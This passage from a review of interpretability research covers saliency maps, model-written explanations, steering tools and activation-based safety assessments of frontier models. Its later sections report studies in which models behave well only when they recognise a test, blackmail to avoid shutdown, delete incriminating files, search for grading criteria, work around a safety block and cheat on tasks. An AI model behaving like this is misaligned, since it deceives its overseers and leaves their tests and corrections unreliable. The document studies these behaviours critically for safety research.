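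The shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the maps as intended. But word length also affected the ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise is probably due to the larger coloured area behind longer words. A word's position within the sentence mattered only in the German study, where capitalised words also got higher ratings. In the first two studies, people gave higher ratings as the session went on.

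People's opinions also influenced their ratings. In the first study, strongly positive or negative words tended to get higher ratings than their shading justified. One participant rated a full stop at 3 despite its red shading, unsure why it would be important. A reader of the Sydney map might similarly play down a high score for "I" because the word is short and seems irrelevant to geography.

Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since every word's bar had the same width, but most of the other distortions remained. Schuff and colleagues also adjusted the colours to cancel the biases they had measured, which removed the drift over the session but introduced a different word-length bias. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length, capitalisation and place in the session with Wikipedia text and SHAP scores,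 so these effects aren't limited to one scoring method or type of text. They also don't depend on the model behind the map, so better language models won't remove them.

### Explanations that language models write

Recent simulatability studies of generative models have mostly tested explanations that the models write themselves, rather than saliency maps. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict the model's answer to an altered question. The volunteers then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

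Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each phase, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the gain may be due to chance. The change in accuracy ranged from a two-point loss to a six-point gain, depending on how Hong and Roth had altered the questions. They conclude that explanations help people predict the model's behavior, but their data give much stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident.

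The volunteers' written reasons show how explanations can help or mislead. When GPT-4's explanation included a general criterion, such as which pupils qualify for free school lunches, volunteers could apply it to the new question. But one volunteer switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would classify police work as dangerous, but this detail did not determine its next answer.

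Many studies save money by using another language model in place of people. Hong and Roth's model judges gained far more from explanations than the volunteers did, about 15 percentage points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that naming the most influential sentence helped more than naming influential tokens, but it used a model judge, so the result may not hold for people. If it does, it would be useful for designing saliency maps.

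The choice of judge can even reverse a result. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations with five models as predictors. Explanations from untrained models gave no benefit. After training, the models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Results also vary by task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions.

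### Showing people a model's activations

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) gave representation readings to people without technical training. Eighty participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. The researchers used the difference of means to compute directions for traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then scored the last token of each participant's instructions along those directions. In one of the study's two conditions, participants saw the scores in a circular chart before chatting; in the control condition, they did not see the scores.

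Participants' guesses differed systematically from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the study compared the guesses only with the scores, not with the chatbot's actual behaviour, so the scores may have been wrong instead. To validate the scores, the researchers had another model write instructions expressing each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. Shorter instructions with the same meaning also produced more extreme scores.

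The chart increased participants' trust but did not change how often they revised their instructions. They had guessed the traits before seeing the chart, so the study doesn't show whether the chart helped them predict anything. Researchers could test whether the extra trust came from the chart's content by showing some participants a chart of random scores. If trust rose just as much, people would be responding to the chart's appearance.

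### Letting people test an explanation by steering

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, combined saliency scores with steering in one tool and watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use it. The model was CLIP, which matches images with text, rather than a language model. A sparse autoencoder split its activations into components, and the tool scored each one with gradient times input, treating the component's activation $a_j$ as the input. Users could then move a slider $m_j$ between −1 and 1 to change that activation:

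$$a_j' = a_j(1 + m_j)$$

A setting of −1 switches the component off, and a setting of 1 doubles it.

In sessions of about 40 minutes, the participants thought aloud while examining two faults. In the first, words written on an image made CLIP misidentify its contents. In the second, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. For each fault, participants first saw only the components' scores, labels and example images, and could use the sliders later.

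All eight participants looked for associations between components and predictions when they had only the scores. With the sliders, all eight changed a component and used the result to judge its role, and six of them stated a hypothesis beforehand. Six came to base their trust on how the model responded. The two who had expressed strong trust earlier had based it on how coherent the explanation seemed. Five said without being asked that their conclusions about causes had limits, and one asked whether the components were independent of one another.

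All eight participants corrected both faults, but sometimes without understanding them. One fixed the first fault after four attempts without recognising the problem or finding the responsible component. In two other cases, participants fixed a fault without identifying the component. Only one understood that the slider multiplied an activation, and four thought it adjusted the model's weights.

A study of eight people can show how people may reason with such a tool and where they get confused, but not how common either is. Even if the participants had been a random sample of practitioners, a result of eight out of eight would be compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The design also partly produced the shift towards causal tests, because nobody could intervene until the sliders appeared. The sliders always came second, so practice may have helped too, and there was no comparison group.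 Labarta and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that both faults were easy to see in the images. The participants warned that correcting one image doesn't show that the correction will work on others.

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), a much larger study that Labarta and colleagues cite, tested only whether people notice steered emotion in text. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at increasing strengths, and 190 participants rated how strongly the texts expressed each emotion on a scale from 0 to 7. Between no steering and the greatest strength, the average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Joy, anger and sadness rose less, and surprise did not rise at all. The texts became harder to understand beyond a strength of about 0.15, less than half the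 maximum.

People also noticed side effects that an automatic emotion classifier largely missed. They rated texts steered towards anger as more disgusted and sad too, while the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell. Studies that rely on automatic scoring may therefore overstate how specific steering seems to readers. But the participants rated only the finished texts and made no predictions about the model. Their ratings show that the vectors changed the emotional tone, but don't show that people could tell what caused the change. A prompt asking for an angry reply might have given the same impression.

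### Misread explanations and misleading ones

If people predict a model's output no better with a saliency map than without one, the map may be wrong or they may have misread it. Researchers could help separate these possibilities by planting a cue that the model relies on. If the map ranks the cue first, they could show the same scores to one group as shading and to another as bars. If only the group shown bars can predict what happens when the cue is removed, the shading is the problem. A more faithful scoring method wouldn't help the group shown shading, because the scores were already right.

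A plausible explanation can mislead people even when they read it as intended. Suppose a chart shows a high "honesty" score for the model's answer about Sydney, but the direction behind the score tracks word association, as Marks and Tegmark feared. A clearer chart would make it easier to wrongly conclude that the score measures honesty. Even if users could predict the model's behavior well, that wouldn't show what the direction represents, because they can learn that the model tends to agree with people without knowing whether it detects when those people are wrong.

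## Use in safety assessments of frontier models

Developers usually test a model for dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, which a capable model may recognise as invented. If it then behaves well, the developer can't tell whether it would also behave well in a situation it believed was real. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, as a key issue for tests of whether a model acts as its developer intends.

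Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how the company tested the model. In one test, Anthropic gave it 100 prompts that each offered a chance to act unethically, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never acted unethically, but more than 80% of its responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test.

One way to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to make them more realistic, and UK AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use a model. Anthropic has also tried steering. Its researchers look for a vector that represents "this is a test", subtract it from the model's activations, and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, some of the good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But the vector may also represent other things, and subtracting it may damage the model,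 so researchers need careful controls to interpret a change in behaviour.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one and find internal features that had become more active during training. Several of the ten features that had grown most on tests of misbehaviour related to fake or fictional content. One of these, labelled "fake or suspicious content", responds to false statements and made-up terms. For the 100 prompts above, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, not the responses, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase.

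They also exaggerated what training had changed. For each new token, they took the final model's logits and added a multiple of the difference between them and an earlier model's logits:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{final}} - z_{\text{earlier}})$$

If the word "test" has a logit of 2 in the earlier model and 3 in the final one, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raises the logit to 4. The amplified model's responses described the scenarios as tests more often, and often earlier in the response. In one scenario, the amplified model's response did this and the final model's did not. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the final model may detect a test without mentioning it, but the evidence is fairly weak because training may just have made such remarks more common.

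For the steering experiments, the researchers collected fourteen vectors that might represent a test or help the model recognise one. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from contrast pairs such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, and tuned the strength by hand to get a visible effect without making the responses incoherent.

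Subtracting any of the fourteen vectors made the model remark on being tested less often. The effect on its actions varied much more. With some vectors the model still never misbehaved on the 100 prompts. With many others it did so on one to five of them, and with the most effective it did so on eight or nine. The results also depended on the test:

| Test | Remarked on being tested, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, vector subtracted | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
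|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random features of the same size as the chosen features. These reduced the remarks less and never led to misbehaviour, so the result depends on which features are subtracted. But ten controls are few. By the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a vector chosen in advance that has a larger effect than all ten gets an estimated p-value of 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The contrast vectors also varied in length, so the random features are a less exact comparison for them.

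In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students, and it has a chance to delete the incriminating files unnoticed. Without steering, the model refused to delete them and didn't mention that this might be a test. When the researchers subtracted a vector that contrasts an AI "undergoing testing" with one having a conversation, the model finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. Anthropic suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested may have contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion, whereas unsteered Claude models that misbehave in such scenarios usually do. The researchers acknowledge that steering may instead have impaired the model's reasoning.

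The researchers also steered the model in longer conversations, in which another model invented a scenario and played it out. In one, Claude managed a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. Without steering, it said that the scenario looked like a test and declined to continue. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature subtracted, it kept production going and called the health effects a manageable trade-off. When the model misbehaved in these conversations, it mostly went along with harmful instructions. It didn't pursue harmful aims of its own, and no steering vector made it behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

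### Why the vectors had different effects

In the longer conversations, the vectors that reduced remarks about being tested more also tended to increase misbehaviour more, though the trend was noisy. On the 100 prompts, some vectors reduced the remarks but left the model's actions unchanged, which would be unexpected if each vector simply weakened one internal signal for "this is a test". Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may involve several internal states, some of which affect what the model says about the test and others what it does, or that some vectors may mix awareness of a test with ethical behaviour.

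An invented example shows why the mixture would matter. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks whether the situation is a test and the second tracks concern about doing harm. Subtracting a vector of (1, 1), which contains both, from an activation of (3, 1) gives (2, 0). This weakens the test signal but completely removes the concern about harm. The model would misbehave more, and a researcher would wrongly attribute this to its reduced awareness of the test.

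Anthropic considers this less likely because its prompts never mention good or bad behaviour. That is only moderately reassuring, since the vectors for rival ethical theories consisted mostly of content their labels didn't describe. A reader's comment on *Steering Towards Automated Grading Degrades Alignment*, a post about steering a Qwen model, suggests how a vector could pick up such content. If training has linked the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, subtracting a vector for human evaluation may also subtract some of the honesty. Comparing each awareness vector with one for ordinary caution would help test this.

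Steering also does not show whether the features matter in unedited runs, so Anthropic tested whether they predicted behaviour there. The final model's responses mentioned tests too often for this analysis, so the researchers used the earlier version and sampled ten responses to each of the 100 prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Their activity on the prompt alone predicted it even less well. The features may contribute to the model's good behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between responses.

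The earlier version was also more sensitive to steering. Subtracting almost any of the vectors eliminated its remarks about tests, and in some cases made it misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that training also improved it in other ways. It adds that this dependence need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

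### Claude Opus 4.6

Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a similar experiment with a better control. The random vectors now came from contrast pairs too, so they differed from the awareness vectors in content but not in how the researchers made them:

| Vector | What the paired prompts contrast |
|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | A variety of system prompts indicating a test or ordinary use |
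| Evaluation awareness (HA) | The same system prompts, followed by a generic user message |
| Testing vs. conversation | An AI undergoing testing and an AI talking to a user |
| Fiction vs. real | A fictional scenario and a real one |
| Random controls | Unrelated events, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station |

The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer. They set the strength to a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle of the model, which was roughly the most they could use without producing noticeably odd outputs.

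In the longer conversations, only the testing-vs.-conversation vector had a clear effect. Subtracting it reduced remarks about being tested and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other awareness vectors and random controls had much smaller effects.

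Anthropic suggests two interpretations of the steering result. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real conversations than its tests indicate. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would make the same check with real users. Steering produces the same result either way, so it can't determine how worried a developer should be.

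Most of the other tests showed no effect. The model almost never engaged in blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, whichever vector the researchers subtracted. Its rates of sycophancy and of helping to deceive users also stayed near zero. To check whether the model was hiding what it knew about biology, the researchers subtracted vectors for evaluation awareness and for refusal while it answered questions about laboratory work. Its accuracy didn't change significantly, so the test gave no sign of deliberate underperformance.

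These results are less reassuring because steering did not fully remove the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic measured unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each response in the blackmail test, then used another model to check whether any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Subtracting the testing-vs.-conversation vector nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, but the rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high.

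The counting rule makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 2% of tokens, independently, the chance of at least one false mention among 50 tokens would be $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, even in a model with no awareness of being tested. The reduction under steering is more informative than the level that remained. But if the remaining signal was real, the steered model still registered a test when it refrained from blackmail, so the experiment doesn't show what it would do if it didn't register one.

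*Steering Awareness* (2025) examines whether models can detect steering. If they can, these experiments face a further difficulty, because an intervention meant to hide a test could instead alert the model to it.

### A planted difference and a book on a shelf

Nobody knows how Claude behaves when it has no suspicion of a test, so Anthropic can't check whether steering reproduces that behaviour. Hua and colleagues could make that check in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* because they had trained their model to behave differently in tests. Their steering suppressed the test behaviour. Anthropic used the group's system prompts for Opus 4.6.

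Their experiment shows that the method can reveal a hidden difference when one exists. It is less informative about false alarms, in which steering changes a model's behaviour for some other reason. The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute found evidence of such false alarms in 2026, when it repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an openly available model.

The team used a scenario that gives a model a chance to commit blackmail. Researchers had reported in 2025 that models would blackmail a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down, a finding summarized in an update to that work, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The team steered GLM-5 at all layers, as Anthropic had done, and checked whether the steering had ruined its performance in mathematics and in using software tools.

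Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that the team built a control vector from "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top shelf", and that this vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one built from prompts about evaluation and deployment. The article is labelled "AI-generated", so its details deserve some caution.

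Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say that it was in an evaluation, after which it didn't blackmail anyone. According to Smith, stronger steering didn't always have a stronger effect, and some vectors made the model both less likely to mention testing and less likely to blackmail when it didn't mention testing.

This is a serious problem for any claim that rests on one vector and a few controls. Suppose subtracting an awareness vector raises the blackmail rate by 30 percentage points. If none of 20 unrelated vectors raises it by more than 5 points, the awareness vector stands out. If three of them raise it by 30 or more, the formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 20), or about 0.19, and the result is unremarkable. Unrelated vectors still seem to be a valid baseline because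 they show how much steering in an arbitrary direction can change behavior, although Smith describes the finding as invalidating them.

The book vector may even have changed the blackmail rate by affecting evaluation awareness, since it changed how often the model mentioned an evaluation. Two vectors with unrelated labels can overlap, or steering with a vector may trigger a process in later layers that has little to do with its label. Researchers could remove any overlap between the book vector and the awareness vector, then steer again. If the blackmail rate still changed, that overlap couldn't be the explanation.

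According to Smith, the team nonetheless thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but it wants more work before anyone relies on them. That is reasonable, because the random controls had much smaller effects than the testing-vs.-conversation vector in Claude Opus 4.6, and one result in GLM-5 doesn't show that the same thing happened in Claude. Still, the GLM-5 result means that developers have to measure the effect of unrelated vectors in each model and each test, preferably with many more of them.

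The team also tried vectors meant to change how the model interpreted the evaluation's purpose, such as testing safety or capability, without hiding that it was an evaluation. Smith reports preliminary results suggesting that these may work at least as well as trying to suppress evaluation awareness.

### Watching activations during training

Developers can also read activations without changing them. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitored the model during training for signs of deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and attempts to cheat on tasks.

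The researchers used contrast pairs to identify sparse autoencoder features for each concept. They then sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. The system flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as a story about a dishonest character. The researchers read the most worrying of the rest. They say they never used the features' activity directly as a training signal.

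The later steps matter because the threshold guarantees many false alarms. If the system watched 50 unrelated features and each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts would have at least one flag. A flag is therefore a reason to read the transcript, not evidence of misbehaviour by itself.

Some of the flagged transcripts did contain unwanted behaviour. In one, the model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work, and eventually found them, while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding this solution might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. The label comes from the texts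 on which the feature is most active, not from a confession by the model, and emptying the files was a valid solution to the task.

Different methods can also suggest different accounts of the same act. In one episode, a safety system stopped Claude Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while it wrote this plan. But a tool similar to the activation oracle, which describes activations in words, presented the workaround as legitimate.

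Anthropic reconciles the two by suggesting the model registered that it was getting around a check but not that this was wrong. That may be right, but the features' labels are broad, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details. The researchers give more weight to a concept if the descriptions mention it consistently across many tokens.

### Saliency for internal features

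Saliency methods also appear in these assessments, mostly to score the model's internal features. In some of the Mythos Preview analyses, Anthropic used gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Such scores call for some caution, because in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments with GPT-2, similar scores matched the measured effects of steering only weakly. Anthropic also used other evidence, including steering experiments.

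The system cards also show prompts with each word shaded by how active a feature is there. Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 does this for the "fake or suspicious content" feature and three others, using a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The shading resembles a saliency map, but it shows where a feature was active rather than which words influenced the answer.

In one case in the Opus 4.6 card, training records provided an unusually good check on the interpretability findings. During training, the model sometimes worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48. Anthropic traced the answer with an attribution graph, which estimates how internal features influence one another and the output. They found a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle also described 48 as the standard answer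 at that point. These results suggested that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The training records supported this explanation, because the problem was mislabelled and the model had received more reward for answering 48.

Researchers rarely have records that fit an explanation so closely. If Claude agreed with a user that Sydney was the capital of Australia, an attribution graph might lead back to a feature for agreeing with users, but the training data would probably contain no single example that confirmed this explanation.

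### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "calm". They argue that these directions influence the model's behaviour, including blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task). They call the resulting patterns "functional emotions" and stress that these don't imply that the model feels anything.

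To find the emotion directions, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

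Sofroniew and colleagues checked that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says how many milligrams of a painkiller they have taken, and only the number varies between prompts. The readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. In a similar pair of prompts, the user says they feel great but has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" reading did not clearly differ between the two prompts at early layers, but at later layers it was higher for the dangerous dose.

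The readings apply to a particular point in the text and don't track a lasting mood. The researchers compared readings at the end of a user's message with readings at the token just before the model's reply, using prompts where the emotions at these two points should differ. The two sets of readings were barely correlated (0.11). Readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content much better (a correlation of 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (0.59).

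Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors affect what the model chooses. They gave it all 4,032 ordered pairs from a list of 64 activities, asked which activity it would prefer in each pair, and used the answers to compute an Elo score for each activity. Activities that produced higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that produced higher "hostile" readings tended to have lower scores (−0.74).

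For the steering test, they added one emotion vector at a time to the tokens describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated rival from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation between reading and preference ($r = 0.85$).

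This is better evidence than success with a single vector, because the readings predicted both the direction and the relative size of 35 separate effects. But the added vector was large, at half the typical size of an activation. Preferences between pairs of activities are also very different from blackmail or cheating, and a vector that makes an activity seem pleasant doesn't necessarily represent an emotion.

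In the Mythos Preview assessment, Anthropic used these vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files that a user hadn't asked the model to delete. It cut off real transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, just before the destructive action, then had an earlier version of the model continue them many times with and without steering.

Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while vectors for negative emotions and for personality traits related to rigour made them less likely. In the original transcripts, readings for positive emotions also tended to rise before the destructive act. Anthropic found that the model was less destructive when it deliberated first, and the most relevant vectors seemed to work by encouraging or suppressing that deliberation.

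A direction's label was sometimes a poor guide to its effect. Features related to breaking rules increased destructive actions in some contexts but reduced them in others, apparently by drawing the model's attention to the violation and making it more cautious. Suppressing every such feature might therefore make the model less careful.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these results fit two explanations. The vectors may represent functional emotions that drive behaviour, or the model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors derived from emotional stories would pick up part of that representation.

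In an invented example, an activation consists of two numbers. The first is high when few options remain, and the second is high when the model is hiding something. Stories about desperate people mostly involve few options, so the "desperate" vector is (1, 0). It gives a high reading when the model is stuck on an impossible task. But if the model produces an activation of (0, 3) while concealing a violation, the reading is 0. Monitoring emotions would then miss the concealment, which is the behaviour a developer most wants to catch.

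Peiris points to an apparent tension in Anthropic's findings. Negative emotions seem to protect against destructive actions, but desperation, also a negative emotion, rises before the model cheats on a task it can't complete. The "desperate" reading falls once the model finds a way to proceed, even a dishonest one. In one case, positive readings rose while the model presented an incorrect mathematical proof. Peiris argues that these changes make more sense if the readings track whether the model has a way forward.

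The argument is reasonable but less decisive than it may seem. Fear can make people cautious and desperation can make them reckless, so different negative emotions could have opposite effects. A model might also represent satisfaction about a proof it wrongly takes to be correct. Peiris objects that such replies make the emotional explanation difficult to falsify, but the situational explanation has the same problem if researchers can choose a suitable situation after seeing each result.

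Peiris also cites Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating without making the model's text sound desperate. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but the text was visibly agitated. Peiris infers that desperation isn't the cause. That doesn't quite follow, since a representation could affect the model's choices without affecting its tone. The finding does show that developers can't reliably identify which vector is influencing the model from the tone of its text.

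Another comparison gives some support to the view that emotion labels are too specific. Peiris reports that, in the Mythos Preview assessment, emotional readings on the tasks the models preferred correlated with the emotion's intensity (0.35 to 0.43). Their correlation with how positive the emotion was was inconsistent (−0.14 to 0.22). Anthropic concluded that the readings tracked engagement more than pleasure. In the earlier study of Sonnet 4.5, however, "blissful" readings strongly predicted preference. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and models differed, but they suggest that a high reading may not mean the same thing in a new setting.

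Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during two episodes of concealment that Anthropic analysed with other tools. In one, the model deliberately widened a margin of error so that its answer wouldn't look suspicious. If the emotion readings stayed flat while features for concealment were strongly active, developers would know that monitoring emotions alone could miss this kind of behaviour. This result wouldn't show whether desperation causes cheating in other episodes.

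Researchers could test that more directly by steering the model with a second vector, one for having few options left, built from unemotional texts such as descriptions of losing chess positions. They could then compare its effect on cheating with that of the "desperate" vector. If both increased cheating equally, the emotional label would add little to the explanation. If the "desperate" vector still increased cheating after researchers removed everything it shared with the chess vector, having few options couldn't be the whole explanation.
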